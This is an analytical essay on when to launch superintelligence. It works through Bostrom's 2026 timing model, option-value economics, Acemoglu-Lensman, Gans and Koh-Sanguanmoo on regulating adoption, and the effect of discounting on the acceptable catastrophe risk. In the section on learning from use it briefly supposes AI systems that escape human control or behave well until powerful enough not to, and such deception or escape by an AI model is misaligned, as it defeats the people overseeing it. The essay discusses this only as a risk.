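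The proviso about where the acceptable risk starts is easy to overlook. It matters for a prize with no perishable part. Let one year of ordinary life before the launch be worth c. Waiting now has an extra benefit, and the acceptable risk becomes

(L − c/V)/(L + s), with V = A + D.

If the prize is entirely postponable, the acceptable risk is 0.47 percent when the prize is worth 2,000 years of ordinary life and 0.90 percent when it is worth 20,000 years. A larger prize makes people slightly less cautious in this case because the pleasures enjoyed while waiting matter less in comparison, and there is no perishable part creating pressure to hurry.

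In practice this exception is narrow. It disappears once the perishable part is worth more than about 42 years of ordinary life, and Bostrom estimates that a successful launch would give people now alive 1,400 years. Where the exception does apply, the acceptable risk rises but stays below 0.94 percent. With Bostrom's figure for the perishable part, counting ordinary life barely changes the results above, and a prize that is nine-tenths postponable still has an acceptable risk of 3.1 percent.

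A second condition is that a catastrophe would destroy the postponable part of the prize as well as the perishable part. If a share k of D would survive, for instance in a machine civilisation, then D alone justifies a risk of d/((1 − k)(d + s)). At k = 0.5 this is 1.9 percent, twice the original figure but still far below the 19 percent that a wholly perishable prize justifies. Adding postponable value to a wholly perishable prize would be a reason for haste only if a catastrophe left more than about 95 percent of that added value intact. Someone who is indifferent between human and machine successors believes it would, and for them a bigger long-run future is, if anything, a weak argument for launching sooner.

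### How much of the prize is postponable

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the ratio of D to A. This is partly a factual question about how long the future will be, but mainly a moral one about how much weight future people should get. The discussion under Bostrom's paper was largely about the moral question. One critic objected that considering only people now alive makes it reasonable to gamble everything on immortality for the present generation, and that previous generations who reasoned this way might have driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories are represented.

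Another commenter defended the focus on living people as a fair description of what most people want. Birth rates are falling worldwide, political debate is nearly always about current voters, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The critic answered that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom thought this was weak evidence of concern for the future, since governments spend much less on these problems than on amenities for people alive today.

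Bostrom seems right about the spending, but low spending shows only that people weigh future lives less than their own, not that they give them no weight. The formula gives a low acceptable risk even when the weights are far from equal. The acceptable risk falls below 10 percent once D is 1.25 times A, and below 5 percent once D is 4.3 times A.

If humanity lasted the full 500 million years on Earth, there would be six million future lives for every person now alive. Bostrom's 1,400 years equals only 14 lives of a century each, so D would be more than 400,000 times A if a year of life counted equally for future and living people. If a future person's year counted only a ten-thousandth as much, D would still be about 43 times A, and the acceptable risk would be about 1.5 percent.

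Relying too heavily on that last figure would be a mistake, because it assumes that the future will last that long and that a person torn between two moral views should add up the value each one assigns. The delegates in a moral parliament might bargain instead, so that the view with the largest numbers doesn't automatically win. They might agree on a launch that is later than the living would choose but earlier than the unborn would.

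## Economic models in which the damage grows with the technology

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, waiting helps because safety work makes a launch less likely to fail. Some economists reach a similar conclusion by assuming that a more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and that society learns over time whether it will. Under these assumptions, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) conclude in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that society should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Their result requires only an ordinary economic planner who discounts the future at 4 percent a year, and doesn't rely on the value of settling other galaxies or of unborn generations.

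### The value of keeping a decision open

The underlying idea appears in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. A government can preserve the land now and still develop it later, but it can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even for someone indifferent to risk, because it keeps the decision open while information arrives. This is called option value, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later helped make it a standard tool for analysing business investment.

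Pindyck (2008), in *Lectures on Real Options*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now is worth $300 on average. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises. Its investment will then be worth $850 next year if the price rises and nothing if it falls, which averages $386 in today's money. Waiting gives up a year's income but is still worth $86 more, because it avoids the case in which the firm builds and then loses $200.

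If the factory's cost and revenue were both ten times larger, building now would be worth $3,000 and waiting about $3,860, so the advantage of waiting would also be ten times larger. But if only the prices were ten times higher and the factory still cost $800, building now would be worth $10,200 and waiting about $9,270. The firm would want to build even if the price fell, so it would learn nothing useful by waiting. In this example, a bigger reward strengthens the case for waiting only if the possible loss grows with it.

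Option value can be large. McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Option value can also make rapid progress a reason to wait even when no harm is involved. In Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company may delay installing an AI system because the system would capture only part of later improvements. But option value depends on information arriving, and as the OECD notes in *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

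### How faster growth can slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. If one happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage is proportional because people would be misusing the same capabilities that make the technology productive. For example, an AI system that gets better at writing prose also gets better at writing disinformation.

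Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let h be the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N, let r be the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, and let ρ be the discount rate. The sector should switch when

N − O > r × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain, and the right side is the expected loss. When a sector is stuck, the loss is everything the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the sector's output every year from then on. Dividing by ρ − g turns a growing yearly amount into a present value. With a discount rate of 4 percent, net damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

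Acemoglu and Lensman use these two growth rates in an example. The old technology starts out as good as the new one and grows by 2 percent a year. They put the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the affected sectors can't switch back, so r starts at 0.5 percent a year. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 3 percent.

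They find that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Their formula also gives the best date for individual sectors:

| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to output | year 18 | year 9 |
| Three times output | year 35 | year 48 |
| Five times output | year 43 | year 59 |

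Faster growth delays adoption when the damage would be three or five times output, but brings it forward when the damage would only equal output.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for delaying adoption: damage grows faster when the technology does, and a short delay gives up relatively little when more of the benefit lies in later years. The second reason is close to the argument about the postponable part of the prize. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption at any given date falls to zero.

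A technology that started out better but improved at the same rate should be adopted sooner, even though its damage would be proportionally greater, because giving up the old technology would matter less. The model therefore supports slower adoption of a technology that improves faster, but not of one that is just better.

### Where the result stops holding

For this result to hold, damage has to grow with productivity. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant in the same example in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth speeds up adoption because output eventually outgrows the damage. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) has a similar case, where the costs of adapting to AI don't depend on how productive it is. A gradual rollout can be best while the gain from AI is small, but above a certain gain, adopting it everywhere at once is optimal.

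The damage also has to be large, meaning greater than the output of the sector that suffers it. Below that level, a sector stuck with the new technology still produces some net value, which faster growth increases. In the example, the threshold is slightly higher, at about 1.3 times output, because faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one. A planner who is unsure how large the damage would be should wait longer if there is any chance that it is large, even if it is small on average.

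Finally, some adoption must be irreversible. If every sector could switch back as soon as a disaster struck, r would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became better than the old one.

Extinction doesn't fit these conditions well. If it counts as zero, it is like damage that exactly cancels output, which is the top row of the table. People lose the life they would have had with the old technology, and that loss doesn't grow with the new one, so faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Binder and Bostrom get a different answer because, in their models, waiting can turn a launch that would have failed into one that succeeds, so launching too early can forfeit the prize. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting can reveal that a technology is harmful but can't make it safe.

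Their result is therefore better support for caution about disinformation, cyberattacks or a permanent tyranny worse than extinction than for caution about extinction. They acknowledge that treating damage as lost output may not work for existential risk.

### If harms appear only in use

For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They also argue that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans thinks their conclusion depends on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues that when harms appear only in real-world use, people learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be best. For instance, a new social media algorithm might look innocuous in short tests but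 change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

In his model a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so full adoption reveals the truth and zero adoption reveals nothing. For example, let full adoption bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3, and let the second period count for 0.9 as much as the first. With no learning at all, the planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm, μ, is below 33 percent. If the planner can learn from use and then undo the adoption, adopting fully in the first period is worth

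1 − 3μ + 0.9(1 − μ),

which is positive as long as μ is below 49 percent. Between 33 and 49 percent, the planner expects to lose in the first period and accepts the loss as the price of finding out.

The best level of first-period adoption in this example is as follows. In the laboratory rows, tests uncover a real harm half the time, however widely people use AI. (The figures follow from Gans's payoff formulas, since the threshold in his draft for the reversible case has a sign error.)

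| How the planner learns | 30% chance of harm | 36% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| From use, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% |
| From use, adoption irreversible | 59% | 44% |
| In the laboratory, adoption reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, adoption irreversible | 0% | 0% |

The disagreement depends on whether learning requires deployment and whether people can undo deployment. If both are true, the planner should hurry. If neither is true, the planner should wait, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If learning requires deployment but nobody can undo deployment, the best choice is in between, with optimists adopting less than they otherwise would and pessimists adopting more. The size of the stakes doesn't affect these results, because multiplying both the benefit and the damage by ten leaves every figure in the table the same.

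Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and for those his argument is strong. Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how millions of people will respond to a product, and a government can often restrict a product that turns out badly. But it can't do so after a launch that has killed everyone, and a partial rollout is little protection against a system that might escape human control, since one copy may be enough.

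His argument is more relevant to the weaker systems that come before such a launch, because companies can deploy those and people can learn from what goes wrong. How much this teaches them about the launch depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. If stronger systems fail in new ways, for instance by behaving well until they are powerful enough not to have to, years of experience with weaker systems could make people more confident without teaching them much about the launch.

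Regulators can also learn from limited use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm to the public immediately and testing it in a controlled "sandbox". After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm.

### A speed limit when the regulator knows less than the company

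A regulator often can't tell what a company has learned about its own technology, or how. The company also has reasons to go too fast, since it may gain more than the rest of society if things go well and bear less of the harm if they don't. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well however the company learns. In their model, the company can learn both by irreversibly scaling up the technology and by letting time pass.

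Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator caps how far the company may scale, and raises the cap only as far as its own evidence justifies. Below the cap, the company chooses freely and pays no tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result.

The proof relies on the company being more eager than society to continue. Any evidence that makes the company want to slow down would make society want that too, so the regulator can safely leave the company alone below the cap. But the company may not slow down when it should, a problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call "weak optimism". Each stretch without an accident leaves the company just confident enough to continue when society, with the same information, would stop. A hard cap limits the resulting losses, which can be unlimited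 if the regulator only taxes development.

A regulator might also be tempted to change the rule halfway through. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the rules with this worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a good reason to replace.

The regulator still has to choose the level of the cap, because the theorem doesn't specify it. It does this by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, which requires judging whether people learn more from the passage of time or from use. The guarantee holds whatever the company might know, but it doesn't protect against the regulator misreading its own evidence.

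The signatories of a 2023 open letter called for a pause on "giant AI experiments", arguing that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the letter premature in hindsight, because AI systems kept growing without causing significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. This supports learning through use, but those systems were too weak to cause the kind of catastrophe that most worries advocates of delay.

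An extension of the model lets a harmful technology become safe over time, for example through safety research, and assumes that harms are harder to fix once the technology is in large-scale use. Waiting then allows time to make the technology safe as well as to learn whether it is dangerous. Scaling up too early hurts society both through the damage itself and by slowing the work that could have made the technology safe.

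## Benefits that a delay destroys for good

Anyone who dies while humanity waits for a safer launch permanently loses their share of the prize. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. A higher salary next year can compensate someone for a lower one now, but making the launch safer for other people can't compensate those who died waiting. The objection holds even if cures aren't instant. If treatments for ageing took five years to arrive after a launch, delaying the launch by a year would still delay them by a year, and about as many people would miss them as if they had arrived immediately.

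Bostrom already took this objection seriously in 2003. *Astronomical Waste* is best known for ranking safety above speed, but near the end he asks what follows from a person-affecting view. His answer depends on whether anyone now alive could live to enjoy the long-run future. If nobody could, each living person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but roughly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important goal among several.

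If some people now alive might live for thousands or even billions of years, they have far more to lose both from extinction and from dying of old age too soon. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of such long lives below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts go wrong. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh speed against safety. Reflective Disequilibrium's *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a blog post discussing this passage, adds that existing people might learn to think faster and so fit more years of experience into each calendar year. People now alive could then have an enormous stake in the long-run future, but each of them would have to survive until the launch to benefit.

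### The basic timing model

Bostrom's 2026 paper puts numbers on this conflict. With yearly death rates of m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, a person's expected remaining life if the launch comes after t years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁.

The first term is the ordinary life that people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting a little longer raises the total as long as the catastrophe probability is above

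p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

which is the acceptable risk. The probability falls to this level after

t* = (1/s) ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, and that is the best time to launch. If p₀ is already below p*, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, s is 0.105 and the acceptable risk is 18.6 percent. Bostrom gives the waiting times below, and the other figures follow from his formula.

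| Catastrophe probability today | Best wait | Share of people now alive who die first | Expected life if launched today | Expected life after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 1,330 years | 1,330 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 2% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 21% | 700 years | 910 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 29% | 280 years | 818 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 32% | 70 years | 787 years |

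At a starting risk of 20 percent, it hardly matters whether the launch comes today or in eight months. At 50 percent, waiting adds 210 years to the average person's expected life even though a fifth of the population dies first. So the deaths during a delay don't automatically justify launching sooner, even for somebody who cares only about people now alive, because a failed launch would kill those people too.

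### Why a bigger personal prize soon stops mattering

As life after the launch gets longer, the acceptable risk quickly approaches its ceiling:

| Life expectancy after success | Acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Acceptable risk if the alternative is later |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% |
| 200 years | 80% | 15.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% |
| 14,000 years | 99.7% | 19.1% |
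| No limit | 100% | 19.2% |

The ceiling exists because people must live until the launch and survive it to enjoy the prize. Suppose the risk is 30 percent, and waiting a year cuts it by a tenth, to 27 percent, while 2.5 percent of people die. A typical person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 70 percent to 71. Even someone hoping to live a million years should prefer the 71 percent chance. If the risk were 10 percent, the same wait would lower the chance of surviving both from 90 percent to 89. The two effects balance at a risk of 19.2 percent.

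There is little reason to rush when the prize is 60 years instead of 40. Once the prize reaches 1,400 years, another tenfold increase adds only half a percentage point.

When the launch can be postponed, the highest risk that justifies launching today is far below the 97 percent that applies to a now-or-never choice. At a risk of 60 percent, never launching gives the average person 40 more years of life, launching today gives an expected 560, and launching in 11 years gives an expected 873.

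The model probably also overstates the pressure to hurry. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives people the right average remaining life, but it makes too many of them die early. In a population of 8 billion it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual toll, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the population. Most people now alive will die several decades from now. Using 0.8 percent in place of 2.5 percent lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6 percent to about 6, and the ceiling from 19 percent to 7. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait grows from eight months to about a decade. (The death rate will climb as today's population ages, so a constant 0.8 percent slightly understates the cost of a long delay.)

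### The old, the sick and the poor

An average hides large differences between people. Applying Bostrom's formula to individuals with different life expectancies gives the following:

| Remaining life expectancy without AI | Acceptable risk | Best wait if p is now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 82% | none |
| 10 years | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 years | 13% | 12.7 years |

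Young people can be even more patient than this suggests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a launch. In terms of survival, that person loses nothing by waiting until their death rate starts to climb. A terminally ill person, however, may die before a later launch.

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick or poor have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success, and the old and sick are also less able to wait. He doesn't calculate how much earlier, but the basic model gives a rough idea. If half the population has 10 years left to live and half has 60, the acceptable risk is 35 percent when everyone counts equally and 40 percent when the first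 group gets double weight.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so the age difference doesn't mean they would prefer a later launch. The gap in remaining years is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

However, the argument holds only if a successful launch would help the poor soon enough to matter. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions aside. If treatments took 20 years to reach poor countries, most of the old and sick people there would die before receiving them, whatever the launch date. They would bear the full risk of a catastrophe, while the benefits went mainly to others.

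Another complication is how to judge who is worse off in terms of lifespan. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans than the years they have had so far. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and one dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has had fewer years but doesn't seem to have the better claim, and their total lifespans are the same. In rich countries, comparing total lifespans again favours an earlier launch, because today's young can expect decades of further medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people now around 80. In poor countries, where many infants die, he thinks the answer is unclear.

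### When extra years are worth less

If each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, the now-or-never result barely changes, but the best launch time changes more. In a version of Bostrom's model where life after a launch is twice as good, these diminishing returns lengthen the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the starting risk is 50 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years. Diminishing returns favor more caution because a catastrophe would take the years people value most, while much of what success adds is years they value less.

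A more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, would change the result much more. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The young would then have decades to lose from a failed launch, the old would have little at stake, and the prospect of living 1,400 years would lose most of its value. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then come significantly later.

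He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence against the idea that life stops being worth much at 70. But the size of the personal prize depends mostly on how much somebody values an extra thousand years, and the study is weak evidence about that. A person could want very much to reach 90 but care little whether they lived to 500 or 1,500.

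### Longer lives without superintelligence

Medical progress that didn't depend on a launch would reduce the harm of waiting. In the basic model, halving the death rate before the launch lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6 percent to 10 percent. Cutting the death rate by 90 percent lowers the acceptable risk to 1.7 percent, and with a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait becomes about 24 years. If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400, a launch would no longer lengthen anyone's life, and the only reason to launch would be to make life better. The effect is weaker in Bostrom's more detailed models, partly because safety progress eventually slows.

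Bostrom imagines that, before the treatments exist, people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then reasonably postpone a launch for 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive at the end. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than their risk over ten years is now.

He doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. But he doesn't estimate how likely it is over the next few decades, which is a real gap in the paper because so much depends on it. Near-superintelligent AI could also make the world deadlier, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the acceptable risk would rise to 32 percent.

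A commenter under Bostrom's paper raised another possibility, cryonics, which is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, some people who died during a delay could still benefit from a later success, so part of the perishable prize would become postponable. Bostrom thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough. But almost nobody uses them, and he considers research on ageing a more promising way to make a longer wait acceptable. He also agrees that if people could become safe as individuals and as a civilisation, a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more careful approach to AI.

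### What living people want

Bostrom's model measures people's interests mainly in years and quality of life, and his critics think this omits much of what people care about. Haggstrom points out that he is an existing person who cares about future generations, yet an analysis meant to serve existing people leaves this preference out. A defender could say that people are confused about their own interests. Haggstrom answers that acting on this belief would be paternalism, which he can't support when it carries a high chance of killing everybody. He also objects that nobody has asked for the world's consent.

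Haggstrom is especially troubled that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. In the basic model, this happens only when safety research achieves nothing. Waiting then has no benefit, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching. If the risk instead falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice in the same model is to wait more than 15 years. Haggstrom's objection is a good reason not to treat life-years as the only thing at stake, but it is weak against the timing model, in which launching at such a risk is the wrong choice whenever waiting would make the launch much safer.

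Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism in the discussion under Bostrom's paper. He wrote that ordinary people want things like happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they understand. He also objected that the surgery analogy seems to let a utilitarian planner decide when the patient should have the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient does decide, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. So he isn't proposing that a planner decide for everyone, but his reply leaves open what would entitle anyone to impose the risk on people who refuse it.

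Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their family roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person may want an earlier one for a parent's sake. That seems right for relatives who are alive today. But many people also want grandchildren who don't exist yet, or hope that their language, religion or humanity itself will outlast them. A failed launch would frustrate all of these wishes, while a delay of a few years would not affect most of them, so these wishes don't cancel out.

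Other commenters disagreed about whether the approach is selfish. One compared it to advising somebody who doesn't want to die and doesn't care about killing other people. Another called this unfair, because a person-affecting view counts the welfare of everyone alive and many altruistic people hold one. The second commenter is right about person-affecting views in general. That commenter also agreed with Kulveit that combining such a view with a crude measure of welfare gives odd results. A person-affecting view can also count people's goals, in which case humanity's survival matters for the sake of living people who want it, even if the unborn have no claims of their own.

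Bostrom replied that real governments take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. Bostrom doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but Kulveit expected readers to take the paper as a case for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Haggstrom is harsher and calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause".

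Another criticism is that death may not be the worst outcome. One commenter feared that the powerful would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch did as much harm as a successful one did good, the acceptable risk in the basic model would fall by half, to 9.3 percent. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk of building one.

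### Counting both the living and the unborn

Someone who cares about both present and future people needs to know how much each group gains or loses from a delay. In the next table, the probability of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The last column includes Binder's background risk of 0.1 percent a year.

| Launch date | Expected life of people now alive, if 2.5% die each year | The same, if 0.8% die each year | Chance of securing the long-run future |
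|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,120 years | 1,120 years | 80% |
| In 5 years | 1,094 years | 1,191 years | 88% |
| In 10 years | 1,023 years | 1,212 years | 92% |
| In 20 years | 844 years | 1,182 years | 96% |

Even at the higher death rate, the living lose only about 2 percent of their expected remaining life from a five-year delay, while the chance of a long-run future grows by a tenth. This loss is small because the first few years lie close to the date that would be best for the living anyway. But between the tenth year and the twentieth, the living lose another 17 percent, and the chance of a long-run future grows by only 4 percent. This is why the best wait was about six years, not several decades, when the prize was split evenly between the perishable and postponable parts.

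At the lower death rate, which is closer to the real one, waiting benefits both the average living person and the unborn for most of the first decade.

The elderly and the seriously ill would lose more than the average person, however. Many would lose their only chance to benefit, and later gains would not compensate them. An ageing head of state or company founder therefore has more reason than most to take the selfish gambles that Binder warns about in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Research on ageing during the delay would be one way to reduce these losses and weaken the incentive to hurry.

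## Discounting the future

Most of the calculations so far value a good year of life equally whether somebody lives it next year or in a million years. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of a 3 percent discount rate, at which £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. The choice of rate matters a great deal over long periods. Damage of £1 million a century from now is worth about £250,000 today at 1.4 percent, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. At 5 percent, close to the rate that his critic William Nordhaus prefers, it is worth less than £8,000. An argument that relies on the next million years therefore looks vulnerable to discounting.

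### What goes into a discount rate

Economists often build the rate from the Ramsey equation, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in a survey of the debate (Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*):

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. δ is pure time preference, a discount on well-being itself just because it comes later. Stern's 1.4 percent combines a δ of 0.1 percent with growth of 1.3 percent and an η of 1. Nordhaus's 5 percent combines a δ of 1 percent with growth of 2 percent and an η of 2, so four-fifths of his rate comes from expecting later people to be richer.

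That part doesn't belong in a timing model that measures the prize in welfare or years of life. An extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but being rich doesn't make an extra year of healthy life worth less. If part of the prize is extra income, the diminishing value of income already makes V smaller. The Ramsey equation also applies only to small changes in an economy whose growth is otherwise given, and a launch would transform that growth.

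People also discount the future because they may not live to see it. The two-part formula already counts this, through the death rate for the perishable part of the prize and background risk for the postponable part. Bostrom leaves mortality out of his discount rate for the same reason. Stern's 0.1 percent is easy to count twice, because it was an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. Dasgupta (2006) calls it a "time/risk discount rate". It equals Binder's background risk, so someone who agrees with Stern should add no further discount to the timing formula.

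Only pure time preference is left, and that is what the discount rate ρ means from here on.

### A floor under the acceptable risk

With discounting, a year of delay reduces the present value of the prize by ρ as well as by the yearly loss rate L. The acceptable risk becomes

(L + ρ)/(L + ρ + s).

The table uses the same safety progress rate as before, s = 0.105, and measures both parts of the prize after discounting. The last column is for a fully postponable prize and a catastrophe probability that is now 20 percent.

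| Discount rate | All perishable | Nine-tenths postponable | All postponable | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.5% | 22% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 12 years |
| 1.5% | 28% | 15% | 13% | 4 years |
| 3% | 34% | 24% | 23% | none |
| 5% | 42% | 34% | 33% | none |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, an endless future of equally good years would be worth only about 33 such years today. A year's delay therefore loses about a thirty-third of the future's value, compared with perhaps a billionth without discounting. The seven-year delay that halves the risk from 20 percent to 10 is a mistake at any discount rate above about 1.7 percent, even though it seemed clearly worthwhile when the long-run future was not discounted.

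With discounting, a larger postponable part still lowers the acceptable risk, but much less than before. At a 3 percent discount rate, changing the prize from wholly perishable to wholly postponable lowers the acceptable risk only from 34 percent to 23 percent, the new minimum.

Discounting also makes the postponable part smaller relative to the perishable part. If humanity lasted another 500 million years on Earth, D would be more than 400,000 times A without discounting, but only about 1.3 times A at a rate of 1.5 percent. This is because most of the years that still carry much weight fall in the next century or two, and people now alive could enjoy those years themselves. The acceptable risk is then about 20 percent, rather than the 13 percent in the table. Someone who discounts at this rate can treat the prize as mostly postponable only if a lot of the extra value would arrive soon after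 the launch, for instance through very rapid population growth.

### When impatience is a reason to wait

The table assigns no value to ordinary life before the launch. When Bostrom includes that value, he finds that discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. Discounting favors waiting because it shrinks the distant prize relative to the years people would live anyway. But it also increases the loss from postponing a better life, which is a reason to launch sooner.

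His formula shows when each effect wins. In the notation of his basic model, with q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch, the acceptable risk is

p*(ρ) = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + s).

Rearranging the terms turns this into a weighted average:

p*(ρ) = [(m₀ + s) × p*(0) + ρ × (1 − q₀/q₁)]/(m₀ + s + ρ).

The first value in the average, p*(0), is the acceptable risk without discounting, about 19 percent. The second, 1 − q₀/q₁, is the risk that someone who cared only about the next few moments would accept. That person gains nothing from a launch that makes life longer but no better, so their acceptable risk is zero. If the launch made life twice as good, their acceptable risk would be 50 percent. A higher discount rate moves everyone's acceptable risk closer to the second value.

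Discounting therefore raises the acceptable risk if 1 − q₀/q₁ is greater than p*(0), and lowers it otherwise. Setting the two equal gives the point where the effect changes sign:

q₁/q₀ = 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s.

With Bostrom's death rates and a catastrophe probability that falls 10 percent a year, discounting is a reason to hurry if life after the launch would be at least 23 percent better than life before it.

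| Quality of life after a successful launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 18.6% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 13.5% |
| Twice as good | 18.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Ten times as good | 19.1% | 26.4% | 32.4% | 38.8% |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best wait by about two years if life would be no better, and shortens it by two and a half years if life would be twice as good.

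Discounting favours an earlier launch only if superintelligence would improve life enough, and that threshold depends on how fast safety improves. If the catastrophe probability fell by only 1 percent a year, life would have to become 3.4 times as good. With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year and the faster safety progress, a 7 percent improvement would be enough. Most people who want superintelligence expect much more than that, so for them discounting will usually favour an earlier launch.

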